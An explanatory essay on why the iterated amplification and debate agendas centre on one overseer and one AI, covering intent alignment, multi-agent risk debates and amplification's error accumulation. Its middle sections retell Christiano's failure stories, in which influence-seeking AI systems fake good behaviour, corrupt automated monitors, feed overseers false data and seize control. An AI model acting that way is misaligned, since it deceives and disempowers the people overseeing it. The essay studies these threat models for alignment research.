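# Why iterated amplification and debate centred on one human supervising one AI

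## What the agendas propose and what their authors feared

Iterated amplification and debate are two research agendas in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Both appeared in 2018 in papers from OpenAI. People train AI systems by showing them how to do a task or by judging the results, which fails once the task is too hard for anyone to do or judge. Both agendas respond by strengthening the judgement of one person supervising one AI. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote both papers, has also described how AI could end in catastrophe, more than once and in some detail. In those descriptions, the damage comes from a whole economy of AI systems acting at once.

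### The vocabulary

Christiano works on prosaic alignment, which is research on aligning AI built with current machine-learning methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence.

He wants such research to achieve intent alignment, which means that an AI is trying to do what its operator wants. A secretary who books the wrong hotel because two hotels share a name is still trying to do what the boss wants, but one who picks a hotel because it pays him a commission is not. In alignment research, the job of telling these cases apart falls to the overseer, the person, or person with AI help, whose judgements train and check an AI system. The single-overseer problem is how to get one AI system to do what one overseer wants.

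The usual labels for situations with more parties come from Andrew Critch, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and David Krueger, then at Mila in Montreal. Their 2020 paper, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treats the use of AI as delegation and labels each case by the number of humans, followed by the number of AI systems. A woman who asks her phone to set an alarm is in a single-single setting. If she also runs a robot vacuum and a thermostat from other manufacturers, the setting is single-multi. A family that disagrees over one thermostat is in a multi-single setting. Multi-multi settings have many of both, as when thousands of drivers at rush hour follow rival navigation apps down the same side street. An institution can count as one human if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one.

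Critch and Krueger doubted that a powerful AI would stay in a single-single setting for long. Outsiders would want a share of the control, and the creators might disagree about how to use the system once they saw what it could do. The creators could also make money by selling copies, and rival laboratories would have strong incentives to build their own systems. Critch and Krueger call this view the multiplicity thesis, and they think research on single-single delegation may handle the added complication badly.

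Critch and Krueger set out two views on whether anyone must prepare in advance for multi-multi settings, which involve many humans and many AI systems. Optimists expect people to coordinate by non-technical means, as governments did in 1987 when they signed the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals, 14 years after scientists discovered the harm. Pessimists can point to the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which Critch and Krueger attribute to the trading algorithms of competing firms. The crash was small and recoverable, but it resembled a many-system failure, meaning a catastrophe that many AI systems produce together, with no single system as its main cause. Critch and Krueger declined to predict which view would turn out right, but they made the value judgement that researchers should think through multi-multi settings in technical detail before the world needs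 the answers.

### The two agendas and their cost

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to several copies of the current model, and combines their answers. The model then learns to reproduce the combined answer, and the cycle repeats with copies of the improved model.

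In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei described debate as a game in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each system trains to win, and the hope is that honest play wins because lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Either method could make AI systems more expensive or less capable. Irving and colleagues worried that a model might need more capacity to play the debate game than to answer the question directly. In that case, systems trained by debate would be weaker than systems trained in other ways, and developers would be less likely to use them. Researchers now use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost or loss of capability that comes with using an aligned AI instead of an unaligned one.

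In the Alignment Forum's entry on the *alignment tax*, Markovial and Dakara describe its two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as any other, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all the performance, so people must choose between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI at all. The actual tax is presumably somewhere in between. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by making algorithms easier to align or by improving those that are already easy to align. Amplification and debate are attempts to reduce the tax.

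### Christiano's stories of failure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) tells a two-part story of AI catastrophe in a world that has deployed AI widely without solving intent alignment. Christiano thought the popular picture, in which one powerful, malicious machine surprises its makers and overpowers everyone, was probably wrong.

The first part is about measurement. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. If the campaigner instead wants to help Bob find out whether Alice would bring about the society he hopes for, trial and error is not much use, because no quick result shows whether the effort has succeeded. Christiano lists similar pairs: fewer reported crimes versus less crime, wealth on paper versus real control over resources, and higher reported life satisfaction versus a good life. People already find the measurable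 goal in each pair easier to pursue. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search enormous numbers of strategies for ones that improve the measurement.

In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", institutions give their AI systems proxies for what people care about. The proxies work for a while, then diverge from those goals. Companies maximise profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Investors who try to do good with their money are surrounded by advisers skilled at making them feel that they have. People notice some of this and repair the proxies, but the world becomes too complicated for them to keep doing so by unaided reasoning, and the repair work passes to systems that also pursue measurable targets. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.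 There may never be a day when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because many people really are getting richer.

The second part adds the risk of AI systems that seek influence. Training tries out many policies (roughly, ways of choosing what to do) and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence for its own ends will also score well once it understands its situation, because doing the job well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such policies. One reason for alarm is that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while only a narrow set matches what the designers intended. But training changes policies gradually, so a model might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to scheme. On balance, he found it very plausible that influence-seekers would appear by default.

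Influence-seeking systems are hard to remove because, if people give more power to systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best way to gain power. Once AI is more sophisticated than its human inspectors, people must automate the checks for bad behaviour, and the systems that do the checking can be corrupted in the same way. Early on, influence-seekers make themselves useful. A few fail conspicuously. For example, an automated company might run off with the money. People fix these small failures, but the fixes may also prevent a medium-sized failure that would have served as a warning.

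Christiano's scenario ends when many automated systems fail together and society depends on them too much to recover. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack pushes some systems outside the conditions they trained for. Their misbehaviour worsens the shock, which pushes more systems outside those conditions, and frightened humans add to it. Systems that had behaved well only because it was to their advantage now have better options. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang". Afterwards, people face many capable influence-seekers that they probably cannot get rid of. He also allows for a quiet version, in which a general gives an order and the automated army ignores it.

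This story depends less on there being many AI systems than its setting suggests. Christiano writes that the worry about influence-seekers is the same whether the reasoning happens inside one computer or across an economy of interacting agents, though he adds that influence-seekers have more opportunities in a messy, distributed world. If AI progress were very fast, he would expect something closer to the popular picture of AI catastrophe, with the same basic problems occurring inside one laboratory.

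Some readers took the story in *What failure looks like* to be gentler than it is. Dylan Matthews wrote in Vox that its first part envisions human irrelevance but not quite extinction. The researcher Carl Shulman objected in the comments under the story that any serious army would by then be robotic, so AI systems in conflict with people would have military force that people could not overcome.

Christiano told a second story in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), after Critch's post about the Production Web, a set of companies that run themselves on AI, reminded him of a draft. In the story, AI takes over factories, finance, logistics and weapons design during an enormous boom. People can no longer follow what the machines do, so they judge the machines by results. When an AI adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, or a factory colludes with its auditors, people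 extend the training signal to punish frauds discovered later, and add auditors for the auditors and more cameras. These repairs work, perhaps for years. Shutting the machinery down remains possible, but no country can do it alone without becoming militarily irrelevant.

By then every AI has learned to make sure that no trouble gets reported. Watchdog systems still raise alarms, but nobody can tell the real ones from the false ones. In the end the machines seize the sensors and data centres, replace the incoming data with permanent good news, and stop or kill the humans who would interfere. The "outer" in the title refers to the training objective, which is to make things look good to human judgement. The systems generalise from this objective as their designers would have predicted, and the objective itself leads to the catastrophe. Christiano did not offer the story as his forecast. He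 thought alignment would be somewhat easier than in the story, society less competent, and the outcome better, and he guessed that the story sat around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), Christiano still told a workshop audience that the most likely route to catastrophe is simultaneous failures across many systems, in a world where AI writes most of the code, makes most of the trades and does most of the monitoring of other AI. He added that this dependence is not bad in itself, and that his optimistic futures also reach a point where AI systems could take over if they all wanted to. He had told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. If failure were certain and total, he would put the loss close to 100%.

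### Whose fears these are

Christiano wrote the stories without his co-authors on the 2018 papers. Of those papers, the amplification paper comes closest to the stories. In it, Christiano and colleagues, including Dario Amodei, give the example of an AI trained to maximise the satisfaction users report, which might learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. They add that at large scales such behaviour "could lead to systemic crashes". That sentence contains the basic idea of the story about measurement, but not the regulators, investors and armies. In the debate paper, Geoffrey Irving and his co-authors mostly discuss worries about the game itself, such as that a judge may believe whatever she already wanted to believe or may fail to follow the argument.

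### The puzzle

Christiano feared a world in which companies, police forces and armies all hand their work to AI and the system as a whole gets out of control. The methods he helped to design rely on one person to judge whether an answer is good. Amplification uses many copies of a model and debate uses two opponents, but both methods use them to help one overseer train an AI. Neither method addresses what happens when many overseers with different goals deploy the resulting AIs against one another.

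One reply is that this is no puzzle at all. The stories describe what happens when the single-overseer problem stays unsolved, so somebody who feared them would naturally work on that problem. Christiano and others who defend the choice have also given more specific reasons, which come to five:

1. Making one AI do what one person wants is a separate problem from making many people and their AI systems get along, and researchers can work on the two separately.
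2. The case of one human and one AI is the more tractable of the two.
3. People with aligned AI can hold their own against competitors whose AI is unaligned.
4. Aligned assistants would help the people they serve to coordinate with one another.
5. Governance, which covers laws, treaties and the rules companies set for themselves, would handle the rest.

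## Christiano's definition of alignment: one AI and one operator

The claim that researchers can treat these as separate problems starts from the definition of intent alignment, which Christiano published in April 2018, before he settled on that name. The definition relates one AI, A, to one operator, H, and does not cover conflicts between H's wishes and those of a second operator. Christiano deliberately made it narrower than other definitions in use.

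### What the definition includes

The definition concerns motives and leaves out knowledge and ability, as with the secretary who books the wrong hotel. Learning more about H would make an assistant better at the job but no more aligned. Christiano even allows that an aligned AI could build an unaligned one by accident.

The central phrase of the definition, "trying to do what H wants", can be read *de re* or *de dicto*. Suppose A goes to buy apples for H because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. On the *de re* reading, A is not trying to do what H wants, because H wants oranges and A is trying to buy apples. On the *de dicto* reading, which Christiano intends, A is aligned because it is trying to do whatever H wants, even though it is wrong about what that is. An aligned A would also have to decide whether to ask H first, weighing how much H cares about the fruit against how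 annoying the question would be.

Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise, partly because the objective developers use to train an AI does not determine what the AI is trying to do. For example, evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but people do not spend their lives trying to maximise it. He thought "what H wants" was even more problematic, and he considered clarifying it part of the alignment problem.

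Christiano accepted that a broader definition would be defensible, but he preferred his narrower one because the broader one would include many problems that he thought were much less urgent and would probably need totally different techniques. Only the difference in techniques bears on whether researchers can solve the problems separately, since a problem just as urgent as alignment could still need other methods.

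### Dai's objection

The definition drew a long discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, read it as a new way to divide the work. The usual division was to define the behaviour people want from an AI and then find a way to optimise for it. In his reading, researchers would instead build an AI that is trying to help and then make it good at helping. Shah called these two parts motivation and competence.

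Shah liked this division partly because people already manage the motivation half. He could imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, but not one working out the best possible behaviour for his goals. He also thought that an incompetent helper would probably cause only small problems, whereas a machine optimising hard for a slightly misstated goal could produce very bad results. An AI that tries to do what people want could still cause human extinction, for instance by building an unaligned successor, but Shah thought this much less likely. He therefore considered motivation the major, urgent difficulty.

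The computer engineer Wei Dai agreed with much of this, but he thought some of the problems that Shah's division moved to the competence side were crucial and urgent, and that putting them there implied they mattered less. These included helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. The second problem exists only if there is more than one AI. Dai later gave the example of Alice, whose AI is aligned with her. If Alice sees something to gain by manipulating Bob, alignment will not stop her from using her AI to do it.

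The example generalises to a world where everyone has an AI aligned with its owner. Every pair of owner and AI would meet Christiano's definition, but we couldn't infer from this how Alice's AI would treat Bob, because the definition only covers how each AI relates to its own operator.

Shah gave a good argument for keeping such problems out of alignment research. He asked what a technical solution could look like. In Alice's case, if she would decide on reflection that she did not want Bob manipulated, an AI properly motivated to help her could already handle the problem. If she would still want him manipulated, a solution would have to make her AI act against her wishes, and it is hard to see where the AI would learn what to do instead, or why Alice would use it. Shah concluded that these problems mostly call for changes in what people do, and he was weakly optimistic that people would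 coordinate. He suspected that Dai was talking about making the future go well, while he himself was talking about getting AIs to do what people want.

Shah's argument is about restraining Alice and does not rule out technical work to protect Bob, who would want an AI that could defend him. Dai proposed research on AI that is at least as good at philosophical questions as at technical ones, so that a user could ask it whether an argument was a sound moral point or a very persuasive attempt at manipulation. Shah hoped aligned AI would provide this defence anyway, as long as it was as capable as the opposing AI. But he granted defence might be a lot harder than offence, and said he had not really thought about it before.

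Dai also questioned the optimism about coordination, arguing that if people could coordinate well enough to deal with manipulation, they could presumably also coordinate to delay AI, and then alignment would not be urgent either. Shah answered that AI development was already under way and hard to interrupt, whereas people had not yet settled how they would use advanced AI and could still agree on norms. Dai asked whether the same argument would have sounded as good when AI development was new.

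### What Christiano conceded

Christiano agreed with Dai that nobody should use a definition to settle research priorities by implication. He said that he should not have written the sentence about urgency and techniques, and that it was not obvious that alignment was a higher priority than the problems he had left out. He still thought these were conceptually different problems. People could disagree about how important each one was, and he wanted to discuss them and try to solve them separately.

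Christiano limited this concession elsewhere in the same discussion. He promised to soften the post, then decided that its wording reflected what he meant after all. He wrote that the narrow definition picks out a single high-priority problem, while the broad one mixes important problems with less important ones. He was still comfortable saying that motivation contained the most urgent part.

He based that judgement on a rough estimate. He put the chance that AI would be solidly superhuman within 20 "subjective years" at more than one in three, and guessed that in those cases misalignment would destroy about 20% of the value of the future. A one-in-three chance of losing 20% is an expected loss of a little under 7%, or about 0.3% a year over 20 years. He thought work on how society's values change was perhaps ten times less cost-effective. He described the case for urgency as "entirely quantitative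 and very empirically contingent."

Dai's estimate was far higher. He thought that well-motivated AI might corrupt human values about as easily as badly motivated AI might cause a catastrophe, and he put each risk above 20% if superhuman AI arrived within the same period. He counted about 20 people working full-time on motivation and none on the corruption of values. Even if Christiano's factor of ten was right, he argued, at least two people should be working on the second problem. Christiano agreed that ten to one was about the right ratio.

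The claim about techniques held up better in the discussion. When Dai asked which problems the definition excluded, Christiano's partial list included other destructive technologies, norms for bargaining between groups with different values, and small, rich groups that use AI to gain the power to destroy the world. It also included making AI better at diplomacy and designing institutions, relative to its ability at physical technology and social manipulation. Someone could plausibly make a great deal of progress on training an AI to help its operator without working on most of these problems. Christiano also objected that a definition broad enough to cover everything that makes AI produce good outcomes would include many problems that would exist without AI.

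### Can A be more than one AI?

Dai raised another difficulty, about a system with two parts. One is an AI that imitates a human who sincerely wants to help H, and the other is an oracle, a superintelligent system that answers questions. The imitation asks a careless question, and the oracle destroys the world while answering it. Dai asked whether this was a failure of motivation or of competence.

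Shah called it a failure of competence, because the imitated human never wanted the world destroyed. He said he would not apply single-agent reasoning to the system as a whole, because it had multiple agents. Dai pointed out that iterated amplification also combines many agents, so if the division into motivation and competence did not apply to such systems, it would not apply to Christiano's own method.

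Christiano thought that a system of many agents could be "trying" to do something, just as a single agent could, provided the system was coherent. His example was a group of agents that had reached a Pareto-efficient compromise, in which no agent could do better without another doing worse. An incoherent system might be trying to do many things at once, and then it might make no sense to ask what the whole system was trying to do. Shah withdrew his general claim about systems with multiple agents.

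So A can be a large collection of AI systems, such as the copies of a model in iterated amplification, as long as they work together for H. The definition does not cover an economy of rival companies whose AI systems work against one another unless the companies have already reached a compromise, and reaching that compromise is the hard part of the problem with many parties.

### The reply that nothing was left out

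Dai raised similar points in the comments under *What failure looks like*, listing five scenarios that he thought the story missed or underplayed. Christiano attributed three to problems other than intent alignment: AI-powered propaganda that leaves everyone effectively insane, groups of people who settle space with their AIs and build terrible utopias, and AIs that lock in a bad version of human values so that they can merge more easily. He added that aligned AI might help with all three. He treated the other two as factors that could make his own scenario worse. In one, AI-run companies merge until a single AI controls a country's economy and then turns on humanity. The other was the older scenario of a sudden takeover.

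Christiano explained that he was only trying to clarify "what happens if we fail to solve intent alignment." Dai had read the story as an account of failure to prevent AI risk in general, partly because a software bug had garbled the post's formatting. If Christiano's description is right, it resolves much of the puzzle about his research. The story has many AI systems because he expects the world to have many. They cause a catastrophe because they are not trying to do what people want, which is the problem he works on.

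His 2021 interview with Filan supports this reading. He again defined alignment for a single system. Asked how a misaligned AI could be so much worse than a bad employee, he said the comparison was not a bad one, but there would be ten bad employees for every human. People would struggle to take the work back because they would have nobody comparably efficient to give it to, and opting out might be a very hard coordination problem. By the time people knew things were going badly, the AI systems might have seized the means of replacing them.

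The danger in this picture comes from the employees being bad. If all ten were trying to do what their employer wanted, the employer would have much less reason to fear being outnumbered. A method that made one employee trustworthy could also work for the rest, so it makes sense to study one employer with one employee even if there will eventually be 100 billion employees.

Shulman gave another reason to think that alignment would keep the story from coming true. He argued under *What failure looks like* that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and to reverse most of the damage from things like Facebook's pursuit of clicks. Shah also expected people to use increasingly capable AI to improve their own reasoning, which would help them notice when a measurement no longer matched what they cared about.

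### The story with aligned AI

We can test the reply by assuming that every AI in the story is trying to do what its operator wants, then asking which events would still happen.

Intent alignment would remove the cause of the failure involving influence-seeking systems, because those systems behave well only until they have better options and so are not intent-aligned. An automated company would not run off with its owners' money, and an automated army would not ignore its general. Accidents could still cascade, because an aligned AI can make mistakes and a shock could push many systems outside their training conditions at once. But the systems would then try to help people repair the damage, and people would not face a population of capable machines that they could not get rid of.

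Intent alignment would fix only some failures of measurement. Suppose a police chief wants less crime, but his AI was trained to reduce complaints because nobody knew how to train it on the real goal, and so it suppresses them. Intent alignment would fix that. But if the chief wants good figures before a budget hearing, an AI aligned with him will help him suppress complaints.

Similarly, if a company's executives want profit and do not care how they get it, an AI aligned with them may manipulate customers and capture regulators. An investor's own AI adviser would no longer flatter him, but advisers working for people who want his money still would. The customers, the regulators and the investor would also have aligned AI, so the outcome would depend on whether it is easier to manipulate people or to protect them. This also makes it hard to see Dai's propaganda scenario as an entirely separate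 problem. He thought it was an extreme case of the trouble with measurement in Christiano's story, and it could happen with AI that did exactly what a propagandist wanted.

Competition would also continue, and a state that slowed down would still fall behind its rivals. Christiano thinks alignment would make competition less harmful, because people could leave the competing to their AI and would not have to adopt more competitive values themselves. In the extreme case, a person could reflect somewhere safe for as long as she liked and take control of her resources when she was ready, provided her AI had held on to them in the meantime.

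Existing institutions provide some evidence that parts of the story in *What failure looks like* do not need misaligned AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, asked in a comment whether Christiano was describing the future or current events. Another commenter, Tobias Baumann, pointed out that organisations already optimise for what is easy to measure, and people and companies already seek influence, though others can usually keep them in check to some degree. Christiano replied that current machine learning is especially good at pursuing measurable goals, and that in some real sense overcoming this required solving alignment.

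Alignment would stop machine learning from widening the gap between what people can measure and what they want, but it would not close the gap that already exists in institutions. The reply is therefore convincing about the endings of Christiano's story, in which people permanently lose control to machines. It is less convincing about the manipulation and arms races that come earlier, because people with perfectly obedient AI could cause both.

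### Where alignment sits among the other risks

Christiano does not think solving alignment would be enough to make AI go well. He told Filan that misalignment was perhaps half of the risk in the early period when AI takes over cognitive work from humans. He found it hard to say whether the other half was technical or social. The other half includes AI that argues so much better than people that it changes what humanity collectively decides it wants, and wars that AI helps start and that then escalate.

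Christiano would leave some later dangers to "the civilization that we become", which AI systems would largely run. If AI speeds up history and a nuclear war follows a few years later, people at the time might blame AI. Christiano compared this to blaming nuclear war on the industrial revolution. He thought this was a reasonable way to assign blame, though it counts a great many risks as AI risks.

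Christiano's definition involves one AI, but he did not expect there to be only one. He told Filan that the great majority of possible outcomes involve many actors with considerable power, and that he found it strange that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) covered such outcomes in a single chapter. He also named research that would help in such a world, including work on AI systems that cooperate effectively with other AI systems or defuse conflicts before they escalate. But he classed this research as making AI more competent, and said he spent almost all his time on intent alignment.

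## Iterated amplification: many copies of a model under one human

Christiano's work on intent alignment centred on iterated amplification. He hoped it could help settle questions such as which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. The training uses many copies of the model, but they all work for the same person.

### How the scheme works

Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, explained the idea on AXRP with the example of planning a trip. If you could hand parts of the job to copies of yourself, one could look up flight prices, another could compare climates, and a third could check travel restrictions. You would then choose a destination using their reports. Iterated amplification replaces the copies of you with copies of a model that has learned to imitate you.

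In their 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X. One round of training works as follows:

1. H receives a question and thinks of a smaller question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the smaller question. H and X repeat these two steps a fixed number of times.
3. H uses the answers to answer the original question.
4. X trains to predict H's final answer from the original question alone.
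5. The next round begins with copies of the improved X.

At first X answers at random, so it can't help H and can only learn the answers H finds unaided. Once X has learned those, H can use it to answer parts of slightly harder questions, and X then learns to answer the harder questions directly. H and the copies together stay slightly more capable than X alone, and X keeps learning to match them. Evan Hubinger puts this compactly in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), writing Amp(M) for a human who answers a question with access to a model M. The simplest form of the scheme is to keep training M to imitate Amp(M).

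If all goes well, the final model approximates an enormous team of copies of H. Christiano calls the ideal version HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can consult a perfect imitation of herself, who can consult another imitation, and so on without end. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, he called this the best precisely specified model he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he also found it pretty problematic.

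The team exists only during training. The finished model answers questions directly and therefore needs much less computation than the team. It may use a method quite unlike H's, so H's approval of each step in training does not guarantee that the model takes similar steps.

Christiano wanted the alignment tax to be small, and in 2017 he gave an example of one he would be happy with. Suppose running H and the copies together costs 1,000 times as much as running the model alone, but they are used only once for every 10,000 runs of the model during training. That adds 10% to the cost of training. If the other safety measures add another 10%, the total increase is 20%.

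### Why the model should stay aligned

The argument that the model stays aligned works by induction. The first overseer is H alone, who is trying to do what H wants. If an aligned overseer trains a model X that is less capable than itself, X will be aligned too. If copies of X then try to help H, H and the copies together are also trying to do what H wants, so they can act as the aligned overseer in the next round. Christiano said in 2017 that nobody had yet formalised the claim that all the models would stay aligned, and that it might not be possible to formalise it completely.

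The argument works only if H is good at dividing up work. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the paper, gives the example of defending a computer network. H must be able to split this into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and combinations of the two. H must also be able to do the smallest tasks, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The split can be inefficient, because X can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one. But the training questions must include all the smaller questions that H will ask, as well as the ones people ultimately care about.

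Combining the copies also must not introduce new aims. A person with thousands of helpful assistants might still end up running a system that pursues something she never wanted. Christiano considered preventing this the main challenge in making H more capable.

Training must also pass on H's aims, not just H's answers, and the model must keep those aims in situations that training did not cover. Christiano thought this was the largest technical uncertainty in the plan. The problem is worse in one version of the scheme, where the model being trained also advises H. The model could then manipulate the reward it trains on, and the manipulated reward would encourage more manipulation. H could guard against this by sometimes working without the model or by consulting an older version of it. In Hubinger's version, H and the copies also inspect the model during training.

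The inductive argument would be fragile if each model had to match H's values exactly, since small errors could accumulate from round to round. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano argued that the models only need to preserve a broader property, corrigibility. A corrigible AI, in his sense, helps its overseers find and correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing, and keep control of their resources. Such an AI might be slightly wrong about what H wants, but it would know that H wants the error corrected, and it would try to build successors that matched H's wishes more closely. Christiano compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam.

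The ravine protects against gradual drift but not against a model that leaves it altogether, and Christiano granted that corrigibility learned in training could fail in unfamiliar situations. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai questioned whether people have a notion of corrigibility that would survive amplification. Christiano was hopeful about the plan as a whole, but in 2017 he thought there was perhaps as much as a 50% chance that the basic strategy could eventually train aligned, state-of-the-art systems of the kind he was considering.

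### One person's interests

Christiano and colleagues compare H and the copies to an organisation, and they expect the copies to be easier to coordinate than people. The copies can work one after another, so tasks do not have to suit parallel work. They are also trained only to solve the problems they receive, so H does not have to manage "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences". If training works, no copy will push for a bigger budget, as a finance department might.

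A scheme with many AI systems can still address the single-overseer problem because all the copies have the same principal, the person on whose behalf they act. The design therefore assumes, before training starts, that the copies have no rival owner and do not bargain with each other. Copies that had drifted from H's aims might still cooperate against H, but that would be a failure of the inductive argument, which the scheme is meant to prevent.

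In the transit example, H decides how much other people's interests count. To compare the two designs, H asks the copies about costs, likely delays, disruption during construction, and which groups of passengers each design would serve badly, then decides how much each of these matters. H may weigh the passengers' interests generously. But passengers who lose their bus route in a real city might go to court or vote out the mayor, while in the scheme they have no AI of their own and no way to refuse the result.

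Now suppose two companies bid to build the system, each with its own AI trained by amplification. Even if each AI served its company perfectly, we would not know from the training whether the AIs would negotiate honestly, collude against the city or sabotage each other's bids, because neither company's overseer was responsible for the other's interests.

The 2018 paper describes H only as a human expert. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an earlier description of a related idea, names the overseer Hugh and lets him use powerful computers, long periods of thought and many assistants. The assistants help Hugh judge better, but he is still the one overseeing the AI.

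Christiano gave a more realistic picture when a reader asked whether the overseer and the user had to be the same person. He said he usually imagined the overseer as something like a Google engineer and the user as something like a visitor to Google's website. The engineer trains the system to answer questions such as what the AI should do to help Alice, its current customer, and Alice gets help because the engineer wants her to have it. The reader pointed out that the AI would presumably refuse if Alice asked for its source code or for help hacking into a bank, so it would help her only as far as company policy allowed. Christiano had already conceded that the engineers' imperfect motives would make the result imperfect for users, much as with other technologies.

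Here, H stands for someone acting on behalf of a company that has already decided what it wants. This fits Critch and Krueger's rule that an institution can count as one human if it is well enough organised. The algorithm could also learn from a team, since it only needs a record of how people split questions and combine answers. But if the team's members had different priorities, the model would learn some mixture of their judgements, and the algorithm has no step that would let them negotiate the mixture.

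Christiano and colleagues put a human at the centre for a technical reason. Their method is for problems with no score or answer key, so someone has to supply the value judgements. H's way of combining the answers implicitly defines a good transit system, and X is supposed to learn those judgements along with the skills. Using one person is the simplest case and makes the research more tractable.

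The comments under *Corrigibility* give another reason to treat conflicts between people separately. One commenter worried that corrigible AI might be bad at cooperating. If Alice can always overrule her AI, then Bob's AI cannot trust its promises any more than it trusts Alice. Another commenter agreed that an AI built to enforce a treaty between two parties could not be corrigible by either of them. It might answer to a court, but people would still have to work out how to build it. This commenter still thought that the problem of making binding commitments could be cleanly separated from the problem of building corrigible AI, because if Alice can find any way to bind herself, she can do so first and then hand the work to a corrigible AI.

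This is a good argument that amplification does not have to solve the problem of binding promises. But it depends on people finding a way to make such promises. Part of the hope for AI cooperation was that AI systems could trust one another where people cannot, and Alice's AI could not offer that advantage if its promises were only as credible as hers.

### How small errors build up

The inductive argument treats each model as either aligned or not. A real model might only occasionally behave badly, and amplification involves querying it very often.

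Suppose H splits a question into ten, splits each of those into ten more, and continues for four levels. Including the original question, this takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 calls. Suppose also that each call fails independently with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and that any failure spoils the final answer. The chance of success is then

0.9999^11,111 ≈ 0.33, or about 33%.

So a system built from parts that each work 99.99% of the time succeeds about one time in three. It would succeed about 89% of the time with one level fewer, and about once in 67,000 attempts with one level more.

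Each round of training splits a question only once, so training does not run this whole tree. But the result is the same if every new model reproduces the failures of the system that trained it. Over four rounds, the failure rate would rise from 0.01% to about 0.1%, 1%, 11% and then 67%.

The assumption that any failure spoils the answer is too pessimistic for ordinary mistakes. If one copy reports that a flight to Paris costs four dollars, H will probably notice. The assumption is more realistic for a copy that is trying to mislead H, which would choose something H would believe. Occasional failures also do less damage if H and the copies give the model a reward instead of answers to imitate. Christiano noted that an overseer who fails 1% of the time changes the reward by only 0.01, so a model trained on that reward should still avoid very bad actions.

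The tree becomes much more reliable if three copies answer every question and H takes the majority answer, provided the copies fail independently. At least two of the three then fail on the same question only about 3 times in 100 million. The tree now needs 33,333 calls, but it succeeds about 99.97% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 states the principle: if voters decide independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. According to an online note, *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, a system of language models called MAKER used voting to complete a million steps without an error. But MAKER worked on a task where a program could check the results, and H often has no such program.

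Voting is harder when a question has many acceptable answers. In 2016, Christiano proposed letting three agents discuss a decision, each suggest an action, and then vote on the suggestions. If one agent is malicious, the other two must be better than chance at recognising a good suggestion. In his example, a question has 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents who choose good answers cannot recognise one another's answers as good, no vote will reduce the failure rate below 1%. The agents must also be about equally capable, because a malicious superintelligence might well persuade two ordinary people who could otherwise outvote it.

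Errors that all the copies share are worse, because voting does not remove them. Copies of one model had the same training, so they may all get the same question wrong. If every copy fails on the same questions, three votes are no better than one, and the system in our example still succeeds only 33% of the time. If just one failure in ten is shared, voting still cannot bring the failure rate below 1 in 100,000 per question, and the chance of success is about 89%.

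Some of these shared errors could come from H, since anything that reliably tricks H may also trick a model that has learned to imitate H. Christiano imagined an agent that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". He suggested dividing the input so finely that no copy had to read the whole phrase. One copy might see only the word "playing" and answer other copies' questions about it. He later added that this method could not work on its own, though he still thought the basic approach plausible.

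### The 2018 experiments

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the training loop on five small computing problems. In one, the model had to say where an item would end up after many applications of a permutation, a fixed rule for rearranging up to 64 items. In another, it had to find the length of the shortest path between two points in a network.

A script stood in for the human. To find where an item would be after 20 rearrangements, it asked the model where the item would be after 10, and then where an item starting from that position would be after another 10. For a single rearrangement, the script could look up the correct answer. A second model learned to imitate how the script split questions, so the researchers did not have to call the script every time. Training started with problems of size 8 and increased the size towards 64 whenever the main model predicted at least 85% of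 its training answers correctly.

The researchers compared this with ordinary supervised learning, in which a model trains on the correct answers. Amplification never saw those answers, but it still learned all five tasks and was at worst modestly slower. It needed about twice as much computation per question, but far less outside help. Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification called the script between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the task.

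Small errors built up here too. The script and the copies needed several correct answers from the model to answer each question, so together they were slightly less accurate on each level of question than the model was on the level below. The researchers had built in some checks. In the path problem, the script considered two candidates for the next step, tested whether each was connected to the starting point, and if both were, kept the closer one. If the model's answers contradicted one another, the script could return a question mark instead of a guess.

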